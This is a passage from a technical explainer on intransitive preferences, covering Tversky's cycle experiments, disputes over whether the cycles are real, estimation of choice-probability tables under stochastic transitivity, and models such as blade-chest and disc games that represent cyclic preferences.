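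Tversky found cycles in hypothetical choices too. He asked 36 students which of two college applicants they would admit, given scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen students passed a similar preliminary test, and Tversky then tailored the applicants' scores to the differences in ability that each student seemed to ignore. Without any of them noticing, these students' majority choices formed cycles in 31% of triples, compared with the 20% he expected from noisy choices that satisfy WST.

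### How comparing attributes can produce cycles

Tversky designed both experiments around a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it looks first at the more important attribute and decides on that attribute alone if the difference exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the person ignores the difference and decides on the other attribute. Suppose the chance of winning comes first and the threshold is 2/24:

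- A and B differ by 1/24, so the person takes A for its larger prize.
- B and D differ by 2/24, which does not exceed the threshold, so the person takes B for its larger prize.
- A and D differ by 3/24, so the person takes D for its better chance of winning.

The result is a cycle: A over B, B over D and D over A. With this threshold, the rule matches participant 1's majority choice in all ten pairs. The car buyers described earlier followed a similar rule, but their choices stayed transitive because the more comfortable cars were also more economical.

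Cycles can also arise when people consider every difference between the options. In Tversky's additive-difference model, a person compares two options one attribute at a time, gives points to the better option on each attribute according to the size of the difference, and chooses the option with more points. Suppose that each 25-cent step in the prize is worth 2.5 points. Points for the chance of winning grow faster than the difference, so one step of 1/24 is worth 1 point, two steps are worth 4 and three are worth 9.

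| Pair | Points for the larger prize | Points for the better chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | 1 | A |
| B and D | 5 | 4 | B |
| A and D | 7.5 | 9 | D |

If points were proportional to differences on every attribute, the person would in effect be comparing two total scores, and no cycle could occur. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this is the only case in which the model guarantees transitivity. With two attributes, transitivity is guaranteed only if both attributes use the same rule for converting differences into points, apart from a change of units. A lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case of non-proportional points, because small differences on the main attribute count for zero.

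Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982, applies a similar idea to the possible outcomes of a gamble. People compare what each option would pay in the same circumstances, and missing a gain twice as large bothers them more than twice as much. Suppose a single roll of a die determines the payouts of three gambles.

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
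|---|---|---|---|
| X | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Y | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Z | $10 | $30 | $20 |

X pays $10 more than Y on four of the six numbers, and Y pays $20 more than X on the other two. Under the regret-aversion condition in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, the gap between $30 and $10 counts for more than the gaps from $30 to $20 and from $20 to $10 combined. A regret-averse person therefore chooses Y over X and, by the same reasoning, Z over Y and X over Z. All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same chances, so any score calculated only from a gamble's own prizes and chances would be the same for all three.

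### Cyclic preferences or changing ones?

In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object that a violation of WST doesn't show that anyone has cyclic preferences at any one moment. They describe an adviser who always meets her student at the nearest of three places on campus. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so the nearest place changes. Over a term, her choices form the same two-thirds cycle as in Condorcet's example, although her ranking is consistent on any given day.

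They therefore used the triangle inequality to test whether a mixture of rankings within one person could explain the choices. In Tversky's data and the other studies they reconsidered, they found violations no more often than the roughly 5% expected by chance. They concluded that preferences "appear to be generally transitive".

A test like this can easily miss real cycles. Participant 1 chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% and E over A 85%. These add up to 2.15, which is more than the maximum of 2 that a mixture of rankings allows. But with only 20 choices per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so chance could explain the excess. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the participant had changing rankings or a real cycle.

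Tversky's statistical test also contained an error, which Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985. His test had rejected WST for five of the eight students, but their corrected test rejected it for only one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) applied more accurate methods and rejected WST for three students. For two of those three, it also rejected a mixture of rankings.

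### Birnbaum's objection

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming" but argued that the triangle inequality is a poor test of transitivity, because choice frequencies don't show which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum illustrated this with two people who each answer all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 separate blocks.

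| Answers within a block | Person with changing rankings | Person with only cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| Cycle in the opposite direction | 0 | 34 |
| **Share choosing A over B** | 66% | 66% |
| **Share choosing B over C** | 67% | 66% |
| **Share choosing C over A** | 67% | 66% |

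Both people satisfy the triangle inequality, although one of them never gives a transitive set of answers.

Regenwetter and colleagues treat each choice as a fresh draw from the person's possible rankings. If that is right, the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the next, and the choice frequencies contain all the useful information. Birnbaum doubts this assumption. Someone who keeps the same ranking for a while will give answers that are consistent with each other, and the available data fit a model with independent errors better than one with independent choices. Nobody can check this for Tversky's students, because the surviving records don't show which answers came from the same block.

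Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model. In this model, a person's true preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they stay fixed within a block but may change from one block to the next. Each answer has some probability e of being a slip. If the experimenter asks the same question twice within a block, the two answers differ only when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they differ 32% of the time, for example, the error rate is 20%. The experimenter can then estimate how often each pattern of true preferences occurs. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already applied this approach to the kind of cycle Tversky predicted.

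The two approaches can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In an invented example with 200 blocks, a person chooses A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 59.5%. These proportions sum to 1.99, which is under the limit of 2, so the choices pass the triangle inequality. But the person makes all three choices, forming a cycle, in 71 of the blocks, compared with about 55 if the choices were independent. The best-fitting true-and-error model without cyclic preferences predicts 49. A model in which the person holds the cyclic preference in 66% of blocks and the ranking A, C, B in the rest, with error rates of about 20%, matches the counts almost exactly.

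Errors can also explain apparent cycles. In *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna found evidence of cyclic preferences using both weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and the triangle inequality. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Birnbaum replied that a mixture of transitive preferences, combined with errors, could produce the same choices.

### Five experiments with the same gambles

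Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's experiment with gambles and four replications that used his gambles, adjusted for currency and inflation. They compared two models of how the probability of choosing the gamble with the larger prize depends on how many steps apart the two gambles are in the list. In the threshold model, which includes the lexicographic semiorder, the probability has one value when the gambles are a few steps apart and another when they are further apart. In the linear model, a simple version of the additive-difference model, the log-odds change by the same amount with every step. Participant 1's choices illustrate how the two models differ.

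| Steps apart | Observed choices of the larger prize | Linear model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% | 74% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 33% |

Participant 1's choices shift gradually towards the better chance of winning instead of jumping at a threshold. For six of Tversky's eight students, the linear model predicted a cycle and fitted the choices acceptably, and it clearly outperformed the threshold model for five of them. Across all five experiments, it also better explained the choices of most people who seemed to have cycles. This suggests that they weighed both attributes and that few ignored small differences altogether.

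Ranyard and colleagues then compared these models with WST and with a mixture of rankings, using a Bayesian method that favours models that fit the data but penalises those that could also fit many other patterns. Three replications tested all participants, without first selecting those likely to have cycles. The table shows, for each condition, how many people's choices were best explained by a model that violates it.

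| Replication | People | Violates WST | Violates the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010 | 30 | 16 | 11 |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, 2011 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| **Total** | 77 | 31 (40%) | 20 (26%) |

The 26% is stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than the 40%, because someone whose ranking changes from one choice to the next can violate WST but not the triangle inequality. But it isn't conclusive, since someone with transitive preferences can still violate the triangle inequality if they make more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

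The violations of WST are unlikely to be accidents. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used one set of a person's choices to predict whether another set would violate WST. A model that violates WST best explained the choices of 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but of only 5 of 31 others. Chance errors wouldn't make violations predictable in this way, but a stable tendency to switch between the same few rankings would, so the successful predictions don't settle whether the preferences themselves were cyclic.

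### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani try to separate preferences from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. They rely on two well-established findings, that people choose more consistently and faster when they have a stronger preference.

Choice frequencies alone can point to the wrong preference. Suppose someone chooses X over Y 60% of the time, preferring X by one point each time, and chooses Y the other 40% of the time, preferring Y by three points. On average, they prefer Y by 0.6 points. Response times would reveal this, because the person would choose Y quickly.

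The method therefore accepts that a person prefers X to Y only if X is ahead at every time limit:

P(choosing X within t seconds) ≥ P(choosing Y within t seconds), for every t

If faster choices reflect stronger preferences, this means that preferences for X of any given strength or more are at least as common as preferences for Y of that strength or more. The average preference then can't favour Y. The noise can be asymmetric and can differ from pair to pair, but it must average out to zero.

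The method also rules out changing rankings as the cause of any cycle it finds in average preferences. Suppose a person's scores for the options vary from one occasion to the next, and the difference in scores determines the strength of preference at that moment. The average strength of preference between two options is then the difference between their average scores. Average scores can be put in order like any other numbers, so these average preferences can't form a cycle.

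Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets. In a 2015 experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues, 60 people made 960 choices each. The other data set came from Kalenscher and colleagues, whose 30 participants faced each of ten pairs of gambles 20 times while lying in a brain scanner. One of them, participant 27, made these choices:

- a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, 65% of the time
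- a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, 90% of the time
- a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400, 60% of the time

All three preferences passed the response-time test, so by this method the cycle reflects the person's preferences. It runs in the opposite direction to the cycles Tversky predicted, because this person chose the better chance when the gambles were close and the larger prize when they were further apart. Participant 26's choices also formed a cycle, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so noise could explain the cycle.

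The method could establish a preference at every step for 21% of the possible loops in the 2015 data and 54% in the 2010 data. The cyclic shares given earlier, 19% and 14% of these loops, are averages across participants. Individual shares ranged from 2% to 40% in the 2015 data and from zero to 50% in the 2010 data.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this "conclusive evidence" of nontransitive preferences, but the conclusion depends on speed reflecting strength of preference in the same way on every occasion. If someone decides faster in one state of mind than in another, even when the preference is no stronger, their response times could make changing rankings look like a cycle. The proof also requires the choice frequencies and response-time distributions to be known exactly. With 20 choices per pair, a 60% majority leaves only eight response times for the less popular option, so some of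 the cycles could be due to chance.

### How common are cycles?

The estimates differ partly because some researchers count people and others count loops. Ranyard and colleagues' figures imply that 53% of Kalenscher and colleagues' 30 participants violate WST, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report violations in 15% of the same participants' loops. These results are compatible because even someone who follows the linear model perfectly, and switches from the larger prize to the better chance at some point along the list, has a cycle in only three to five of the ten triples of gambles. If 53% of people did this, between 16% and 27% of triples would be cyclic.

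Counting cycles can also exaggerate or hide how far someone is from having a ranking. *Transitivity of preferences* gives the example of a person who prefers the higher of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cyclic triple. If they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100. In both cases, reversing that one choice would restore the ranking.

The choice of statistical method matters just as much. For participant 1, the standard test finds no significant conflict with a mixture of rankings (p = 0.34), but Ranyard and colleagues' Bayesian comparison favours the linear model with a cycle over the mixture by a factor of about 14,000. The standard test rejects transitivity only if the data clearly contradict it. The Bayesian method favours the linear model because it predicts all ten frequencies closely with only two adjustable numbers, and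 penalises the mixture because it could have fitted many other results. A transitive model that made equally precise predictions might narrow the gap.

All these percentages also depend on the options offered. Tversky showed this by giving 36 other students three versions of his gambles. With the original version, 13 students met his criterion for a likely cycle. When he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, 6 did, and when he cut the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10, 8 did. Researchers have mostly looked for cycles in gambles like these, where one attribute improves steadily as another gets worse, so their results are a poor guide to how often cycles occur among everyday options.

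The way an experimenter presents the options also affects how often people's choices are transitive. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to form an overall judgment of each option when they see the options one at a time, and to compare attributes when they see the attributes one at a time. In an election campaign, voters might judge each candidate as a whole if the candidates give separate speeches, but compare them issue by issue if the candidates debate one issue at a time. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) supports this with three experiments, including a preregistered replication. Some people violated transitivity even by the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole.

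## What can be learned if only a ranking is assumed?

Choices can follow a clear ranking and still fit no set of scores, as the four cars showed. An analyst who expects this can drop the scores and assume only strong stochastic transitivity (SST). The aim is still to estimate the whole table of choice probabilities from a limited number of choices, but the entries now only have to be in the right order, with no formula connecting them. If the rows and columns run from the best option to the worst, the probabilities must rise or stay level along each row, because the opponents get weaker, and fall or stay level down each column, because the options get worse.

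### Sorting and smoothing

Suppose people make 100 choices for each pair of four options, with these results.

| Row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The first task is to find the order. C wins 204 of its 300 comparisons, A wins 187, D wins 125 and B wins 84, which suggests the order C, A, D, B.

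| Row over column | C | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second task is to smooth the table. C should do at least as well as A against B, but people chose C over B 74% of the time and A over B 82% of the time. The closest table that satisfies SST, measured by squared differences, replaces both figures with their average, 78%, changes the entries for B over C and B over A to 22%, and leaves the rest alone. The gap of eight points has a standard error of about six, so chance could explain it. If SST holds, the 78% is based on 200 choices instead of 100, so choices between one pair help to estimate the probability for another.

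The least-squares method of Shah and colleagues tries every possible order, smooths the table for each, and keeps the order that requires the smallest total squared change. In the example, the order C, A, D, B changes two probabilities by 0.04 each, for a total squared change of 0.0032. Any other order reverses at least one majority of 60% or more, and smoothing would have to move that pair to 50:50, which adds at least 0.01 to the total.

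The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four options to about 2.4 billion billion for 20. Smoothing the table for one order is quick, so the difficulty is finding the best order. Shah and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that no fast method can find the least-squares answer in general. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options.

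### How accurate can the estimates be?

Shah and colleagues measure accuracy by the average squared error, which is the squared difference between the estimated and true probability, averaged over all n² cells of a table with n options. They mainly study a demanding case in which people compare each pair only once, so that the raw results are all zeros and ones. For the SST table that is hardest to estimate, the error of the best possible method lies between two limits:

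c₁/n ≤ average squared error ≤ c₂(log n)²/n

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants that don't depend on n. If the choices follow an additive score model with a known link function, the best possible error falls as 1/n. Dropping the link function therefore slows the improvement by at most a factor of (log n)².

This is surprising, because an SST table can contain a different probability for every pair, while a score model has only n scores. But neighbouring entries in a large sorted table are mostly similar, so averaging the single choices within a block of entries can give good estimates of their probabilities. The unknown order also adds less difficulty than the number of possible orders suggests. For 100 options, 525 error-free answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the order, and the data contain 4,950 comparisons.

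No method can make the average error shrink faster than 1/n, even if the analyst knows the order. Suppose each option always beats every option two or more places below it. SST then allows the probability for each pair of neighbours to be anything from 0.5 to 1, whatever the others are. With only one observed choice per pair, the analyst can estimate each of these n − 1 probabilities only roughly. Their total error is therefore proportional to n, and averaging it over n² cells gives an error proportional to 1/n.

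If people compare only a random fraction p of the pairs, pn replaces n in the main rate. With 1,000 options and a tenth of the pairs, an analyst can expect roughly the same accuracy as with 100 options and all the pairs.

Score models have a larger advantage when people compare each pair many times. The results in *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2018) imply that with k choices per pair, the best possible error under SST falls roughly as 1/(n√k). A correct additive model has only n scores to estimate, so its error falls as 1/(nk). Collecting 100 times as many choices per pair would therefore cut the error by a factor of 10 under SST and by a factor of 100 under the additive model. Once k reaches about n², assuming SST no longer improves substantially on the raw frequencies. For 100 options, ignoring constants,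 that is about 10,000 choices per pair.

### Singular value thresholding

Singular value thresholding estimates the table without searching for an order. The statistician Sourav Chatterjee had already analysed it for tables of this kind, and Shah and colleagues proved a better guarantee. The method has four steps:

1. Write the results as a table, with 1 where the row option won and 0 where it lost.
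2. Split the table into a sum of n simple patterns. In each pattern, every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, multiplied by the strength of the pattern, which mathematicians call its singular value.
3. Subtract 2.1√n from each singular value, and discard any pattern whose strength would fall to zero or below.
4. Add the remaining patterns together. Raise any negative entry to zero and lower any entry above one to one.

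The randomness of individual choices spreads across all the patterns, and in a large table it is unlikely to give any of them a strength above about 2√n. The true probabilities are concentrated in a few strong patterns, so most of what the threshold removes is noise.

SST tables need few patterns because options with similar average chances of winning have similar rows of probabilities. Under SST, one of any two options does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so the differences between their rows can't cancel out in the averages. We can therefore divide the options into s bands, with averages that differ by at most 1/s within each band, and give all the options in a band the same row. This adds an average squared error of at most 1/s. The simplified table needs only s patterns, but estimating them from noisy choices adds an error of about s/n. The total error is smallest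 when s is about √n, which makes both errors about 1/√n.

Shah and colleagues prove that the method can't improve on this rate for all SST tables. If the better option always wins, the sorted table has ones above the diagonal and zeros below it, so the ranking is easy to read off. But reproducing the sharp edge along the diagonal takes many weak patterns, and the threshold removes them. This leaves an error of about 1/√n even though the choices contain no noise. A lower threshold would keep these patterns but also too much noise when the options are equally good.

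The fixed threshold can also distort the estimates in tables of moderate size. With 100 equally good options, the main pattern has a strength of about 50 and the threshold is 21, so the method would shrink probabilities of 50% to about 29%. Another version keeps patterns above the threshold at full strength and has the same error rate. Shah and colleagues also suggest choosing the threshold by checking predictions against choices left out of the fit.

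### When a score model never improves

Shah and colleagues compared thresholding with Thurstone's model on five kinds of artificial table, averaging each result over 20 trials. The results table shows how the average squared error changed as they added options.

| True choice probabilities | Thurstone's model | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Thurstone's model | Falls as 1/n | Falls faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n |
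| Follow the Bradley-Terry model | Falls, with a fairly good fit | Falls faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n |
| Random values from 0.5 to 1, sorted to satisfy SST | Falls as 1/√n | Falls as 1/√n |
| 0.9 for the better option in every pair | Never improves | Falls as 1/√n |
| Random values drawn one diagonal at a time, within the limits of SST | Never improves | Falls as 1/√n |

In the fourth case, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Thurstone's model then predicts that A beats C 99.5% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. No choice of scores can correct this for all the pairs at once. A link function that jumps from 10% to 90% when the difference in scores changes sign would fit perfectly, so the error comes from the normal curve, not from additivity. But in the tables built from the car example, the error persists for every link function.

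Thresholding was less accurate than Thurstone's model when that model was correct. Real choices may resemble either kind of table. For instance, a Bradley-Terry model fitted Kattner and Gast's data on paintings well, and an analyst with similar data would gain little by giving up scores.

### Counting wins

A simpler method is to rank the options by how many comparisons they win and then smooth the sorted table. Under SST, a higher-ranked option never has a lower expected win total. Mao and colleagues report that a method based on win counts has the same 1/√n error rate as thresholding and takes little longer than reading the data. They cite Shah and Wainwright among earlier researchers who estimated rankings from such counts. Unlike thresholding, smoothing also ensures that the final table satisfies SST.

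The 1/√n rate comes from noise in the win totals. With one comparison per pair, chance shifts an option's total by up to about √n wins, so the method can easily swap two options whose expected totals are that close. Those two options could still have very different probabilities of beating about √n of their opponents. If such swaps affect most of the n options, the squared errors add up to about n√n, and dividing by the n² cells gives 1/√n.

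Ranking close competitors also takes a lot of data. If each of 101 options meets every other option once, the standard error is up to five percentage points for one option's win rate and up to about seven for the difference between two win rates. Separating two options whose true win rates differ by one point, with a margin of two standard errors, could take about 200 choices for every pair of options. The counts are still useful if SST fails, because they estimate each option's average chance of winning, called its Borda score.

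Another approach is to look for the order that contradicts the fewest choices. Shah and colleagues prove that this works when every pair has a clear majority, such as at least 60%. In that case, an algorithm can find the order in polynomial time, and smoothing the sorted table gives an error of at most about (log n)²/n. But the running time grows as such a high power of n that they couldn't include the algorithm in their simulations.

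Without clear majorities, the order with the fewest contradictions can be badly wrong. Shah and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of options:

| Row over column | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Group 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Group 3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Group 1 should come first because it does better than group 2 against group 3. But choices between groups 1 and 2 split evenly, so putting group 2 first contradicts no more choices on average than putting group 1 first. Win counts also include the results against group 3. With 300 options and one comparison per pair, a member of group 1 wins about 200 times and a member of group 2 about 175 times. The member of group 1 has the higher total about 99% of the time.

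### Faster algorithms since 2018

Several researchers conjectured that no fast method could match the exhaustive search. In *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018), Mao and colleagues announced the first fast method whose error falls faster than 1/√n. Its error falls as n^(−3/4). They later published the full proof.

Their method first ranks the options roughly by total wins. It then divides the opponents into blocks according to this order and compares the options on their wins against each block. Suppose there are 10,000 options, and one is expected to win 50 more comparisons than another, with the whole difference coming from a block of 400 opponents. The standard error of the difference in total wins can be as large as 71, so chance could hide the difference. Within the block, the standard error is at most 14, so a difference of 50 is much easier to detect.

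This method still compares options two at a time. *Better Algorithms for Estimating Non-Parametric Models in Crowd-Sourcing and Rank Aggregation* (Liu and Moitra, 2020) combines evidence from many options at once, which can reveal differences too faint to detect between any two of them. The error of its estimates falls at a rate close to n^(−5/6).

*Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2023) gives a method that reaches the same rate and also works when people have compared only some of the pairs. For a group of options whose order is still unclear, the method compares the options already placed above the group with those already placed below it. If both do about equally well against some opponent, the options in between must too, so results against that opponent can't help to order the group and the method ignores them.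 It then uses the strongest pattern in the remaining results to separate the group further, and repeats the process.

The table compares the methods when people compare each pair once, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Average squared error | Increase in options needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding or win counts | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Mao and colleagues | n^(−3/4) | 22 times |
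| Liu and Moitra; Pilliat and colleagues | n^(−5/6) | 16 times |
| Exhaustive search | n^(−1) | 10 times |

The gap has therefore narrowed but not closed. In their December 2025 survey, *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, Carpentier and Verzelen still gave n^(−5/6) as the best rate for a fast method under SST. With 1,000 options, the remaining difference is a factor of about three, ignoring constants and logarithms. That difference probably matters less in practice than whether SST holds.

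Pilliat and colleagues did close the gap for a more general problem, in which workers answer questions and a better worker has at least as good a chance of answering each question correctly, but the questions follow no order. Their fast method recovers the ranking of the workers at a rate of n^(−5/6) when there are as many questions as workers, and even an unlimited search can't do better. Under SST, the opponents follow the same ranking as the options, which makes the better rate of 1/n possible.

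Some evidence suggests that a gap could be permanent, though it comes from a related problem and doesn't cover SST. *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (2025) studies seriation, which means arranging objects in a line so that similar ones are close together. It finds that a broad class of calculations, which researchers use as a stand-in for all fast methods, fails in cases where a slower search could succeed.

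### Why MST and WST are too weak

Human choices satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) more often than SST, so similar estimates under MST would be useful. Shah and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4 that this is impossible with one choice per pair. However many options there are, the average squared error of any method stays above a fixed level for some MST tables. The same is true of weak stochastic transitivity (WST), which permits even more tables.

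Four options are enough to show why. Suppose an analyst knows that the ranking is A, B, C, D and that choices split evenly in three of the pairs.

| Row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | any value from 0.5 to 1 | 0.50 | any value from 0.5 to 1 |
| B | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | | | 0.50 | any value from 0.5 to 1 |

MST requires P(A over D) to be at least the smaller of P(A over B) and P(B over D). Since P(B over D) is 0.5, P(A over D) only needs to be at least 0.5. Using C instead of B gives the same lower bound, because P(A over C) is 0.5. The three open entries can therefore take any values in their range, and learning one doesn't narrow down the other two.

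The same alternating arrangement works for any number of options, n, and leaves at least an eighth of the n² cells unrestricted. Under SST, comparisons with a new option help to estimate the existing probabilities, but in these MST tables a new option mostly adds probabilities that the analyst has to estimate separately. The only way to make those estimates more precise is to repeat the choices for each pair. With 100 choices per pair, the standard error of each frequency is up to five percentage points, and MST can't be relied on to reduce it substantially.

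Rastogi and colleagues found a similar result for an easier task: deciding whether two sets of choices, such as those of two age groups, come from the same table of probabilities. Their test assumes nothing about the table, and they proved that assuming MST or WST can't improve its sensitivity by more than a constant factor. Assuming SST might allow a more sensitive test, but they showed that with one choice per pair in each set, no fast test can gain much from SST if the planted clique problem is as hard as computer scientists believe. That problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to one another in an otherwise random network.

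WST can help an analyst who wants only the best option, not the choice probabilities. The analyst can offer two options repeatedly, keep the one chosen more often, and test it against the next option. If every observed majority matches the true one, WST implies that the last option kept is chosen at least half the time against every other option. A hundred options require only 99 of these contests, far fewer than one for every pair. If the true majority is 60% in each contest, about 260 choices per contest give a 95% chance that all 99 results are right. A contest with a true majority of 51% would need about 27,000 choices to be as reliable.

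## How can a model represent cycles?

Under strong stochastic transitivity (SST), every table of choice probabilities implies a ranking of the options, so SST can't describe a cycle. Without SST or a replacement, each pair would have a separate probability, and we couldn't use choices within tested pairs to predict choices within untested ones. A model that allows cycles needs another way to connect the pairs, and most such models use the log-odds.

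### Splitting the log-odds

A table of log-odds is a skew-symmetric matrix, so the entry for B over A is minus the entry for A over B. If a Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, every entry is a difference between two scores. Any other table is the sum of a table of such differences and a remainder that scores can't explain.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1, B over C are 1, and A over C are 0.5, so people make these choices 73%, 73% and 62% of the time. An option's score is its average log-odds against all three options, counting zero against itself. This gives A a score of 0.5, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.5.

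| Pair | Log-odds | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the remainder, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by the same amount. Mathematicians call this split the Hodge decomposition, and Hamilton and colleagues note that every skew-symmetric matrix has exactly one. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds (1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25), so scores account for two thirds of that total.

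*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for larger tables. Each other option C forms a loop with A and B, and the loop's total is the sum of the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The remainder for A over B is the sum of these loop totals divided by the number of options. The example has only one loop, so the remainder is (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5. Elo ratings can reproduce the probabilities exactly only if every loop of three adds up to zero.

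The remainder can be large even when the choices contain no cycle, although people often call it the cyclic part. In the example, people usually choose A over C. A cycle would appear only if the remainder were larger than 1, the difference between the scores of A and C. In the earlier game, player 1 beats both opponents 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The players have a clear ranking of 1, 2, 3, yet the remainder is 0.98 per pair. Player 2's score is 0.78 higher than player 1's, but the remainder is larger than this difference and makes player 1 the favourite.

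### Giving each option a short vector

The remainder has an entry for every pair, so storing all of it would save nothing. A common solution is to give each option a few numbers and calculate the remainder from them.

A model can represent cycles if it rates each option on several skills and lets the value of a skill depend on the opposing option. For example, the value of one football team's attack might depend on the other team's defence. If each skill has a fixed weight, the ratings add up to a single score, which can't produce a cycle.

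The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, works this way. Each option has a "blade" for attacking and a "chest" that others can attack. In one version, the log-odds of A over B are

blade(A) × chest(B) − blade(B) × chest(A) + score(A) − score(B)

If blades and chests are lists of numbers, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. In another version, A gains an advantage when its blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's chest. Both versions reduce to the Bradley-Terry model when all blades and chests are zero.

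One number for the blade and one for the chest are enough for a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors, with all scores equal.

| Option | Blade | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.41 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.71 | 1.22 |
| Paper | −0.71 | −1.22 |

The log-odds of rock over scissors are 1.41 × 1.22 − (−0.71) × 0, or about 1.73, so rock wins 85% of the time. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock at the same rate. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of games would predict 50% for every pair.

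The numbers are easier to understand as points on a graph, with the blade on the horizontal axis and the chest on the vertical axis. The three points lie 120 degrees apart on a circle whose squared radius is 2. The log-odds between two points equal the product of their distances from the centre times the sine of the angle between them, which here is 2 × 0.866 = 1.73. Each option usually beats any option less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Moving the points further from the centre makes the results more lopsided. For example, a squared radius of 5.3 gives win rates of 99%.

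Balduzzi and colleagues use the same formula in their multidimensional Elo. They keep an Elo rating for each player and use the vectors only to approximate what the ratings leave unexplained. They tested the simplest version, which gives each player one rating and a vector of two numbers, on results between eight Go programs (seven variants of AlphaGo, and Zen). Three of the programs formed a cycle.

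| Pair | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network over AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, while multidimensional Elo picks the right one in all three. Across all eight programs, the typical error falls from about 11 percentage points with Elo to 5 with multidimensional Elo. But eight programs form only 28 pairs, and multidimensional Elo uses 24 numbers to describe the programs, so a close fit is weak evidence that it could predict new pairs.

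### Strength and consistency

The disc decomposition of Bertrand and colleagues gives each player a point (u, v) on a graph, as in rock-paper-scissors, instead of a single score. The log-odds that A beats B are u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B). They call this a disc game. If every player has v = 1, the formula becomes u(A) − u(B), so an ordinary Elo game is a special case.

A disc game is cyclic if the points surround the centre of the graph. If all the points lie within half a turn of one another, as seen from the centre, the players have a ranking. Apart from borderline cases, Bertrand and colleagues prove that there are no other possibilities. When there is a ranking, one can choose the coordinates so that every v is positive, and the formula becomes

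log-odds of A over B = v(A) × v(B) × (strength(A) − strength(B))

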